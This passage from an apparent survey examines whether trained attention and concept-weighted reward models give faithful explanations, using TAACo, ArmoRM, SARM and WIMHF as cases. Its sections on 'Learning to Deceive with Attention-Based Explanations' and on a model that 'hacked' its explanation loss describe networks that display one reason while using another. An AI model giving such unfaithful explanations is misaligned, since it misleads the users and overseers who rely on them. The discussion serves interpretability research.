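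In Patel and Chernova's interpretation, training on reasons teaches the network to reason more like the user. If every noisy chore among a user's 40 examples takes place in the kitchen, the network can't learn from the recommendations alone whether noise or the kitchen is the problem, but it can learn this from the user's stated reason. A network that learned to rely on noise would then do better on a noisy chore elsewhere, such as vacuuming the bedroom. On this reading, the extra 6.5 points of accuracy, or about 26 of the roughly 400 chores, come from using the right concepts, and the explanation shows which concepts the network used.

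The reasons contain a lot of information to learn from. A reason picks out one of perhaps 56 inputs, which is almost 6 bits, while a preferred behaviour picks out one of four options, which is at most 2 bits. With only 40 examples, the extra information would probably make a difference.

A less favorable interpretation is that the explanation loss only taught the network to predict what the user will say. The last layer's attention would reflect those predictions but needn't control the recommendation. Accuracy could still improve. To predict mentions of noise, the network must learn to represent noise and this user's attitude to it, which might improve recommendations in ways unrelated to the reason given for a particular chore. The extra task might also make training more stable.

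The ablation can't distinguish between these interpretations, because the two accuracies should rise under both. Other measures of a concept's influence should also move towards the user's reasons if training changed how the network reasons, but should stay roughly where they were if it changed only the reasons displayed.

### When trained attention hides what a model uses

It is well established that a network can learn to display one thing and use another. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put as little attention as possible on words they needed. One task was to label Wikipedia biographies as being about a man or a woman, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. Before the extra training, 96.8% of the attention fell on pronouns. Afterwards almost none did, but the model still labeled every biography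 correctly. Without access to the pronouns, it was right only 63% of the time.

Pruthi and colleagues traced two ways the information got through. In networks that mix words before the attention step, neighbouring words carried it. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the model was still right in over 99% of cases. In a network without such mixing, the numbers representing the pronouns grew larger, which made up for their small weights. Information could get through in either way in TAACo. The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students thought gender had influenced 66% of an occupation model's predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones.

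TAACo's explanation loss contains nearly the same penalty as the deception experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, which add −λ log(1 − a) to the training loss, where a is the total attention on the forbidden words. For small a, this is about λa, and the experiments worked with λ at 0.1 and 1. TAACo in effect treats every input the user didn't name as forbidden. Its penalty is the total weight on those inputs times 20, or times about 0.36 if the software averages over 56 inputs instead of adding them up.

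The comparison is limited because Pruthi and colleagues chose words that their models needed, whereas most of the inputs a TAACo user doesn't mention really are irrelevant. If the user's stated reason is the true one, the network loses nothing by relying on it. Problems arise when people's reasons don't match their choices. Suppose a user says the robot shouldn't tidy the bedroom because the things there are fragile, but also refuses to let it touch the pillows. The network would do best by basing its recommendation on the bedroom being private while displaying fragility as the reason. The explanation would then repeat the user's stated reason without revealing that their choices depend on privacy.

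### What happens when people supply the reasons

More direct evidence comes from studies that, like TAACo, train attention to match reasons people have given. In text, these reasons are usually rationales, the words a person marks as justifying a label.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model to judge the attitude or effect of one party in a sentence towards another. For example, in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the important word is "hurt". Training the model's attention on rationales improved the results by about 5 to 8 points across four versions of the task.

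They then checked faithfulness by masking each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. They counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching it. On a collection of sentences about who helps or harms whom, training on human rationales reduced this count from about 8.5 to 2 for correct predictions, bringing attention into line with what the model used. A hundred rationales were enough for nearly all of this improvement.

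On a second collection, of opinions in the news, training made the model more accurate and its explanations more convincing, but the explanations remained unfaithful. Accuracy at classifying attitudes rose from 62.4% to 68.7%, and people who compared the two sets of highlighted words preferred the trained ones about twice as often as the untrained ones. But searching the words in order of attention took 17 words to reach the most influential one, which was worse than searching in random order.

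Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the rationales made the difference. In the collection where the method worked, rationales averaged fewer than two words. In the other, they averaged more than four, including words such as "over" that the model probably didn't need. This is encouraging for TAACo, whose users tend to give one or two concepts per chore. However, the classifier in their model received only the attention-weighted mixture. TAACo's classifier also receives what the residual connection carries past the last layer, so the reasons TAACo displays could differ more from what determined its decision.

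The closest test of the two readings is in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024). They trained a transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with an additional loss that pushed the top layer's attention towards human rationales, much as TAACo does. They then used several methods that the training had not targeted to measure which words mattered.

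The table gives their scores for how well each method's ranking of words matched the human rationales. A random ranking would get about 50.

| How word importance was measured | Ordinary training | With attention trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention (the trained measure) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention combined across all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
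| ALTI (traces contributions through the layers) | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX (splits the output into each word's contribution) | 58.5 | 58.4 |

The trained measure changed greatly, while one of the others rose modestly and the rest hardly changed. When Ferreira and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that only the top layer had come to resemble the human rationales. They concluded that the model had "hacked" the loss by leaving its real computation in the lower layers, where the loss could not detect it.

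Performance on new kinds of text still improved. The average score on one outside set of film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer training runs went badly, while the score on the original kind of review stayed the same. So a model can predict better after training on human reasons without relying on those reasons more than before. This removes the main reason to think TAACo's 6.5-point gain shows that it reasons as the user does.

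TAACo differs from this model in ways that could matter. It has only two layers, it learns from 40 chores instead of thousands of reviews, and its inputs are concepts instead of words. Fewer layers leave fewer places for a hidden computation, though one earlier layer and a residual connection are enough. The reasons could also help TAACo much more, so they may have influenced its recommendations as well as the explanations it displays. But the burden of proof should fall on those who claim the explanations are faithful. Until someone applies other measures of influence to TAACo, it is safer to assume that its explanation accuracy shows how well it predicts the reasons users will give.

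The gain in accuracy may also not carry over to other settings. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four small language models on human rationales, using the same type of loss as TAACo. Average performance improved on six of 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. These 27 improvements, out of 56 combinations of model and task, are about as many as chance would produce. Only 10 of them were consistent across repeated training runs, and five of those were for BERT.

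Some gains were large. BERT improved by 14% at recognising arguments on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar topics. TAACo also has to handle unfamiliar cases, so it may benefit too. But Kamp and colleagues could not predict which tasks would benefit. They had expected rationales to help most when the model could reach the right label from the rationale alone, but found no reliable relationship. They measured only performance, so their results don't show whether attention became more faithful where training helped.

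### Tying the display to the decision

One way to make a trained display more trustworthy is to keep the model from bypassing it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that attention fails as an explanation because a classifier's training doesn't reward keeping each word's representation close to the word itself. One of their remedies is to penalize the squared distance between the two. In TAACo, a similar penalty would discourage the first layer from putting information about sleep in the noise position.

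Their results support using attention as an explanation in the networks they studied, but their definition of faithful weights depends partly on whether the weights fall on words a human reader would consider relevant. This repeats the confusion of faithfulness with plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. The penalty would also leave TAACo's residual connection in place.

Ferreira and colleagues tried a more forceful approach, in which they trained attention combined across all layers, which is harder to hack, and required the explanation loss to stay low. This time agreement with the human rationales also rose on the other measures, from 59.0 to 87.9 for ALTI and from 58.5 to 76.9 for DecompX. But making the model rely on the words people had marked also made it a poorer classifier. Its score on ordinary film reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and it did worse on every outside dataset.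 If the same is true of household preferences, a robot that used its owner's stated reasons might be wrong more often than one that only displayed them.

Training can also target faithfulness separately from agreement with people. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses one loss to match human rationales and two that depend on the model's own behaviour. The sufficiency loss is low if the model does about as well with only the selected words as with the whole text. The comprehensiveness loss is low if the model does much worse without those words.

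In the smoothie example, these losses would detect whether the stated reason affected the recommendation, which TAACo's losses can't. Suppose the network gives "no action" a probability of 62%, and the stated reason is that people who enjoy making food might prefer to do it themselves. If removing that concept lowers the probability to 30%, the penalty on the recommendation rises from 0.48 to 1.20, and the concept clearly mattered. If the probability only falls to 60%, the penalty barely changes, and the comprehensiveness loss would push the network either to choose a different reason or to start using this one. TAACo's explanation loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on whether the user named the concept.

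Ghasemi Madani and Minervini improved on earlier methods by 11% on a set of sentence pairs and 3% on a set of common-sense questions, using a combined measure of faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. Part of that gain is in sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which they used both to train the network and to measure faithfulness. A network trained to change its output when its stated reason is removed might learn to do so without relying on that reason in ordinary use, so a TAACo trained this way would still need checking with a test not used in its training.

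## Preference models that add up concepts with visible weights

A simpler head than TAACo's transformer multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, as PARAssist's regression does with the demands of a task. This avoids the gap between the displayed reason and the decision. The sum produces the reward, so anyone with the scores and weights can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

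### Reading a contribution

If an answer has concept scores c₁ to c_k and the head has weights w₁ to w_k, the reward is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k

The choice between two answers depends only on the difference in their rewards, so a concept's effect on the choice is its weight times the difference between the answers' scores on that concept. The table shows this calculation for the two answers about exercise, using invented numbers that give the same rewards as before, 1.0 for the short answer and 2.0 for the padded one.

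| Concept | Weight | Short answer's score | Padded answer's score | Effect on the padded answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | +1.1 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

The padded answer gets the higher reward because it is longer, although being less helpful slightly reduces its lead. A developer who doesn't want length to count can set the verbosity weight to zero. The rewards then become 0.8 for the short answer and 0.7 for the padded one, and the predicted chance that a person picks the padded answer falls from 73% to about 48%.

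Correctness adds 0.3 to both rewards but has no effect on the choice, so a large weight doesn't show that a concept mattered for a particular pair. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 would have the same effect as 1.0 does here.

Unlike TAACo's attention weights, these contributions have a sign and take the concept score into account.

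The drawback is that a plain sum can't represent how concepts interact. For example, it can't give noise more weight when the user is asleep unless someone adds "noisy while the user is asleep" as a separate concept.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

In reward models too, the right weights depend on the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it is a request for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, in which a small network sets the weights based on the prompt. ArmoRM is the forerunner of the concept-based reward models described below.

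ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 concepts, from helpfulness to code readability. Wang and colleagues froze an existing opaque reward model and trained one linear layer on top to predict ratings from eight datasets. For each prompt, the concept weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Most of the concept scores rose with verbosity, and no negative weight could offset that. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple λ of the verbosity score from each concept score, choosing λ so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and a λ of 0.5. The model then uses 0.6 × (helpfulness − 0.5 × verbosity), which gives verbosity a weight of −0.3. Multiplying out the formula reveals this penalty, but an explanation that lists only the 19 weights would omit it.

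Laguna and colleagues make several criticisms of ArmoRM:

- Some concepts repeat. ArmoRM has two versions of helpfulness, and its "truthfulness" is close to its "correctness". Wang and colleagues kept them apart because people had rated one dataset and GPT-4 the other.
- The concept labels are spread unevenly across datasets, which could bias the scores.
- The underlying language model had already trained on the same preference data, so its internal representation may contain more than the concepts.
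- Nobody evaluated the concept scores themselves.
- ArmoRM assumes that all concept labels are available. This is less convincing, since its training simply skips missing ratings.

Laguna and colleagues' own model, CB-RM (Concept Bottleneck Reward Model), has the form

r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The network that sets the weights receives only the prompt, so it can't favour one answer directly. It can only change how much each concept counts for both.

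The data come from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge based on GPT-4o compared pairs of answers on all ten concepts. Laguna and colleagues used an older language model as the encoder because newer ones may have been trained on the dataset.

Ten labels for every pair would be expensive if people had to provide them, so CB-RM chooses which ones to buy. For each pair and concept, it estimates how much a label would reduce its uncertainty:

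expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the averages run over several plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first answer is more honest and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero. CB-RM therefore requests labels where plausible versions of the model disagree and avoids pairs for which they all predict about 50%.

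Over five runs, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the concepts with the most variable scores made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule.

The experiment can't show whether people's preferences really are a weighted sum of concepts. Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the judge's concept labels, so the labels suit an additive head almost by construction. They also didn't compare CB-RM with an opaque reward model, so it remains unclear how much accuracy its design loses.

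### Letting a language model find the concepts

A fixed list of ten concepts may omit one that matters. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model propose the concepts instead. They explained preferences from twelve sources: people, two opaque reward models, and nine versions of a language model acting as a judge.

The examples came from eight domains, including legal questions, food, travel, software and safety. Gemini 1.5 Pro read small batches of answer pairs and suggested concepts that might explain why one answer won. After removing duplicates, Calderon and colleagues had 624 concepts, 75 of which appeared in at least half the domains. Gemini then rated each pair on the relevant concepts about as well as human annotators did.

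The head is a logistic regression whose weight for each concept has two parts:

weight in domain d = b + s(d)

The part b is shared by all domains, and s(d) is the adjustment for domain d. Concepts that appeared in fewer than half the domains have only s(d). Training penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. It also favours shared weights that predict well by themselves, so that the model can handle domains it wasn't trained on.

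Calderon and colleagues report each concept's importance as a "lift", the relative rise in the probability of winning when the concept rises by one step. If the current probability is p and the weight is small, the probability rises by about p(1 − p) times the weight. Dividing by p gives (1 − p) times the weight. The average p is 0.5, because the data contain every pair in both orders, so

lift in per cent = 50 × (b + s(d))

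Suppose clarity has a shared weight of 0.08 and an adjustment of 0.04 for legal questions. Its lift on those questions is 50 × (0.08 + 0.04) = 6%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53%. The shared weight accounts for two-thirds of that lift.

With concept ratings based on direct comparison, the model predicted 65.5% of people's choices. With only shared weights, it predicted 62.3%, so people seem to want different things in different domains. Across all twelve sources, the difference was smaller, 78.4% against 77.7%.

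The weights suggest that people and models reward different qualities. Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights for people. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had no weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-experts favour answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't easily check the facts.

### Explaining a model by imitating it

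The weights in ArmoRM and CB-RM produce the reward, whereas the weights Calderon and colleagues use to explain GPT-4o belong to a separate regression fitted to reproduce GPT-4o's choices. The regression gives a much weaker kind of explanation, even though the charts of weights may look alike.

One reason is that the copy is imperfect. It reproduced between 78% and 85% of the language model judges' choices, but only about 70% of the two reward models' choices. It can't explain the remaining 30%, where it chose the other answer.

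An explanation can also predict preferences correctly but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose an opaque reward model simply gives longer answers higher scores. If the list of concepts includes "comprehensiveness" but not length, the regression will probably put a large weight on comprehensiveness and predict well, so the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify causes, although judges tended to prefer answers written to suit their own top concepts.

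Imitation is still useful when no one can inspect a judge's internal workings, as with all human annotators and many commercial language models. It also lets researchers compare very different judges using the same concepts.

### Concepts from inside the model

An additive head can also use patterns already present inside a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model, SARM.

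A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list using a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. It then uses the active features to approximate the original list. Training minimises the approximation error, which tends to make each feature capture a pattern that recurs across many texts, such as arithmetic or insults.

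SARM applies this to the middle layer of a language model and discards all the layers above it. In one of the smaller versions, 144 of about 49,000 features can be active for each answer. The reward is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_Mw_M

where z is the strength of a feature, w is its weight and M is the number of features. Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on about 80,000 preference pairs, with no concept labels at all. Afterwards GPT-4o named the features by reading passages that activated them. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one named for ethical considerations has a weight of +0.000706.

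Some of the names don't fit well. One of the passages that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a polite closing line inviting further questions, so an answer might receive part of its reward for ethics because it ends politely.

The features are also less fixed than the design suggests, because Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but retrained the layers below it to predict preferences. This resembles Koh and colleagues' joint training with no penalty on concept errors. GPT-4o named the features once this training was finished, so the names at least describe the final model.

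*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but its head passes 256 measurements based on the autoencoder's features through a layer of 512 hidden units. The effect of one feature then depends on the others, so no single weight shows its contribution.

### What a dataset rewards and what one annotator wants

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe the preference data itself. The method, WIMHF, subtracts the embedding of one answer from the embedding of the other. An autoencoder describes this difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it. A language model names the features, and a logistic regression estimates how each one affects the choice after accounting for answer length.

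Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets and found that preferences often conflict between them. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material.

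They then reversed the preference in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of a safety test right, up from 8.9% with the original data, and its overall performance didn't suffer. Guessing would get 25%. This is good evidence that the feature matches a real pattern in the votes, whatever its exact name should be.

A weight can still be easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. These answers seem to have lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Dislike of the topic is an unlikely explanation, since about three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

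WIMHF can also give each annotator a personal weight. For feature j and annotator a, the model is

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β_{j,a}z_j + γℓ)

where z_j is the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α and γ are the same for everyone. The personal weights β_{j,a} follow a normal distribution around the average for the dataset, and its standard deviation τ shows how much people differ. The largest τ, 0.42, was for paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The next largest was 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs.

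Movva and colleagues adjusted this one weight for each annotator, starting from the average and using 1 to 16 of the annotator's conversations. With 16, a standard measure of predictive accuracy rose by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, choosing ones where the answers differed clearly in format helped more than choosing at random.

The gain is small, but it is easy to see what the system has learned about the user because only one number changes, whereas TAACo trains a whole network for each person. A developer can also let users personalise formatting while keeping the weights on political features the same for everyone.

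### What visible weights cost in accuracy

The table shows the closest comparisons with opaque models. ArmoRM and SARM have benchmark scores out of 100. WIMHF is measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model with visible weights | Test | Its result | Opaque model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Calderon and colleagues | People's choices in eight domains | 65.5–66.0% | 66.0% |
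| SARM, largest version | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| WIMHF | Seven preference datasets | 0.672 | 0.766 |

ArmoRM outscores the model it was built on, but its training also used more than half a million rated examples, and this extra data may explain the gain. On the newer RewardBench 2, it scored 66.5, below several opaque models of the same size.

Calderon and colleagues' regression matched the best language model judge, which combined eight sets of ten examples. A language model fine-tuned on the same data is a fairer comparison, and it reached 65.8%. The two opaque reward models scored only about 58%, probably because most of these domains use Reddit upvotes as the preference.

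SARM beat a larger opaque model, but its two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Zhang and colleagues didn't test opaque models of those sizes. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered the largest version's score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features seem to help.

WIMHF lost the most accuracy but has by far the shortest explanations. With about four active features, it achieved roughly two thirds of the opaque model's improvement over guessing. SARM's explanations are also exact, but a complete one would list well over a hundred contributions. Showing a user only the top few would make it readable but would leave out much of the sum.

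### Correcting a visible weight

The strongest practical argument for these models is that people can find a bad incentive and change it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* with a reward model based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They turned the constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them in their experiments. They estimated the weights, which are the same for every prompt, from rankings that a language model made with the constitution as a guide.

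When the rankings came from Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. This would have been hard to notice in an opaque reward model. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty, used the new rewards to select training answers, and trained Gemma on those answers. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for kinds of text not in the training data.

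The bottleneck also blocked some bias without any correction. When Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained. Concept-based reward models mostly did not, because their concepts record whether an answer treats people differently by gender but not which gender it favours.

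The effect of changing a weight on the reward can be calculated exactly, but the effect on a language model trained with that reward is harder to predict. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful. The weights can't control behaviours missing from the list of concepts. Even with a large penalty on sycophancy, a sycophantic answer can get the higher reward if the preference model mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score.

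### What the weights leave unexplained

With ArmoRM and CB-RM, readers can see that correctness had a weight of 0.5 for a certain prompt, but not why. Both models use a neural network to set the weights, and that network is as opaque as an ordinary reward model. It might give safety a high weight because the prompt is dangerous, or because the prompt contains a word that was common in dangerous prompts. SARM and the model by Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed weights, but these can't adapt to the prompt.

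Correlated concepts are also a problem, because different weights can give the same rewards. If "helpful" and "informative" always receive the same score, weights of 2 and 0 give exactly the same rewards as weights of 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. The penalty that Calderon and colleagues use adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, so it would rule out 3 and −1 but be equal for the other two. The choice between those two would be arbitrary, yet choosing 2 and 0 would lead to the explanation that informativeness doesn't matter at all. Setting the weight on "helpful" to zero would also remove the whole effect in the model with weights of 2 and 0, but only half of it in the model with weights of 1 and 1.

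Real concepts are rarely identical, but many are similar enough for this to matter. ArmoRM's two versions of helpfulness are an obvious case. The finding that factuality has no weight for people may be another, if a related concept such as expertise received the weight instead. Calderon and colleagues' model of human preferences gave non-zero weights to between 6 and 52 shared concepts, depending on the strength of the penalty, although they report that the leading ones stayed roughly the same.

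When concepts overlap, the weights of a model trained to imitate another are less reliable as an explanation than a model's own weights. If ArmoRM puts all its weight on one version of helpfulness, that weight accurately describes how ArmoRM works, even if chance in training decided it. But if a regression that imitates GPT-4o does the same, it may give weight to a concept that had no influence on GPT-4o's choices.

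Finally, a concept's name can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. Movva and colleagues checked this by giving a language model only a feature's name and asking it which answer in a pair had more of that feature. The correlation between its judgements and the feature's actual values averaged 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 names in each dataset passed a significance test. A correlation of that size means the name accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the feature, though some of the mismatch will come from the language model's own errors.

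They also compared the features with the reasons annotators wrote. At least one of the four active features matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This result makes the feature names more plausible, but the comparison, like TAACo's explanation accuracy, measures agreement with what people say about their choices.

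## When concept scores are wrong or carry hidden information

The head's exact arithmetic doesn't help much if the concept scores are wrong. If GPT-4 rates a steel mug as fragile, a robot can leave the mug alone and faithfully report that rating as its reason, but the decision is still bad. A score can also be right about its concept and carry other information, which the head uses without the user noticing. This hidden information is harder to detect than a wrong score, because the score looks correct when someone checks it.

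### How much wrong scores cost TAACo

When Patel and Chernova corrected TAACo's scores to match the reasons users had given, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.89, so the corrections removed about 60% of the mistakes.

One bad score was the pot's rating for involving an open flame. That rating makes some sense for a pot on a gas stove, but GPT-4 gave it without knowing that this pot was going on a shelf. TAACo would reuse the rating for every later chore with a pot.

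Mixing cake batter is a harder case, because no single score would be right for both the participant who trusted the robot with it and the one who was particular about cooking. Patel and Chernova suggest that people differ on whether being particular about food applies to cake batter at all. Someone can be fussy about a stew but think of baking as following instructions. GPT-4 gives both people the same score, so the network receives a wrong score for one of them. A better language model would probably correct the error with the pot, but it can't solve this problem as long as everyone shares one score.

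The 0.89 is a favourable estimate of what better scores could achieve, because the corrections used the reasons users gave for the test chores. If a user wants the robot to leave the smoothie alone because they enjoy making food, the correction might raise that concept's score from 0.89 to 1 and leave dozens of others unchanged. This makes the score more accurate, but it also singles out the concept that decided the case. The network could learn that a score of exactly 1 often marks the user's reason.

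In a real home, the robot has to choose before the user has explained anything about that chore. More accurate scores from a newer language model wouldn't include the hint, so the gain would probably be less than 18 points. But a newer model could also fix errors in concepts that users hadn't mentioned, which the corrections left in place, though those presumably mattered less.

### Checking scores against people

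A more direct check is to compare a language model's scores with people's. Calderon and colleagues had six students each compare 40 pairs of answers on ten concepts. For each concept, the students chose the answer that fitted it better, or marked the answers as equal or the concept as irrelevant. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.27 between pairs of students and was 0.33 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the students' majority vote.

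This doesn't show that Gemini was the better judge, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any one person. But Gemini's judgements were at least as close to the majority as an individual student's 85% of the time, and Gemini passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators at a strict setting.

The students agreed little with each other. Their kappa of 0.27 is close to the 0.23 that Patel and Chernova found for whole preferences about chores. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the students' low agreement weakens the idea that everyone agrees on the concepts and differs only in how they weight them. If people can't agree which of two answers is clearer, a clarity score can match a typical person's judgement and still be wrong for a particular user.

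Models that learn their concept scores from labels also inherit mistakes in the labels. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong concept labels reduced performance by 25% in some cases. They expect such errors to be common, since an audit of a standard image collection found that 12% of its animal pictures had wrong labels, even though the labels only had to name the animal. Annotators also get tired, and many concepts are subjective. Even a correct label can become wrong during training, when software crops the beak it describes out of a photograph.

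Their remedy, borrowed from preference learning, treats a recorded label as better than the model's own guess but not necessarily correct, and so makes smaller adjustments. If the model gives the recorded label a 50% probability, the adjustment shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. At 10%, it shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81, so a wrong label still has nearly its full effect when the model gives it a low probability.

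### Concepts learned from other data

Developers often have no concept labels for their task. One solution is a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which keeps an existing network frozen and adds a small layer that turns the network's internal numbers into concept scores. The labels for training that layer come from a different dataset or from a vision-language model. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

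The experiment used artificial images of shapes with different colours and textures, whose true concepts were known, and the task was to sort them into 36 classes. For each set of concept scores, it compared two heads. One learned from the scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If a score for "striped" really measures stripes, the correct rule should work well.

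| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of the scores | Accuracy with the learned head | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

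The learned head was almost perfect every time, even when the concept scores had little to do with the concepts they were named after. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did barely better than guessing, although 85% of the concept scores were right. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a score of "absent" is usually right but not very useful.

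A head can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Suppose the frozen network describes an image with two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are the arbitrary mixtures 2a + b and a − b. Adding the mixtures and dividing by 3 gives a, and subtracting the second mixture from a gives b. The head can therefore recover both numbers, whatever the concepts are called. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random mixtures on photographs in 100 categories.

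In the experiment, random labelling errors did almost no harm, because they pull the training in different directions and mostly cancel out. Consistent errors are more worrying because they don't cancel out. If a labeller marks "boat" whenever there is water, the layer learns to detect water and label it "boat".

GPT-4's errors are probably consistent, as the pot example suggests, and TAACo's head also learns from the scores as they are. Its 70.9% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the scores mean what their names suggest. But a head trained on 40 chores has much less opportunity to learn to compensate for bad scores than one trained on thousands of images. The improvement to 0.89 also suggests that it hadn't learned to, since corrections would otherwise have added little.

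Developers can get some warning of this problem without any concept labels for the new task. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task's own. The more easily it could separate them, the worse the concept scores were, with a correlation above 0.9. A similar check might help developers who want to use a reward model on legal advice when its concept ratings come from everyday chat.

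### How a correct score can hide information

Leakage, the information in a score beyond what its name covers, can occur even when the score is always right about its concept. Suppose a user wants the robot to leave a chore alone if it is noisy or dangerous. Half of all chores are noisy and, independently, half are dangerous. Let c₁ be whether a chore is noisy, c₂ whether it is dangerous, and y whether the robot should leave it alone, so that y = c₁ OR c₂.

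The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(c₁; y) = H(y) − H(y given c₁)

The robot should leave three quarters of the chores alone, which gives H(y) = 0.81 bits. If a chore is noisy, the answer is certain. If it is quiet, the answer depends on danger, which is present half the time, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so noise carries 0.31 bits of information about the right choice.

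Now compare a clean noise score with a leaky one.

| Noisy? | Dangerous? | Clean noise score | Leaky noise score | Leave it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| No | No | 0 | 0.1 | No |

The leaky score identifies noise correctly every time if anything above 0.5 counts as noisy. A cutoff of 0.25 on the same score also predicts the right choice every time, so the score carries all 0.81 bits of information about the choice, and the head can ignore the danger score.

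This becomes a problem when the user corrects a score. Putting away the kitchen knives is quiet but dangerous, so the leaky noise score is 0.4 and the robot correctly leaves them alone. Its explanation is that the task is noisy, since noise is the only score the head uses. The user knows that knives aren't noisy and corrects the score to 0. This also removes the head's only information about danger, and because 0 is below the cutoff of 0.25, the robot now picks up the knives.

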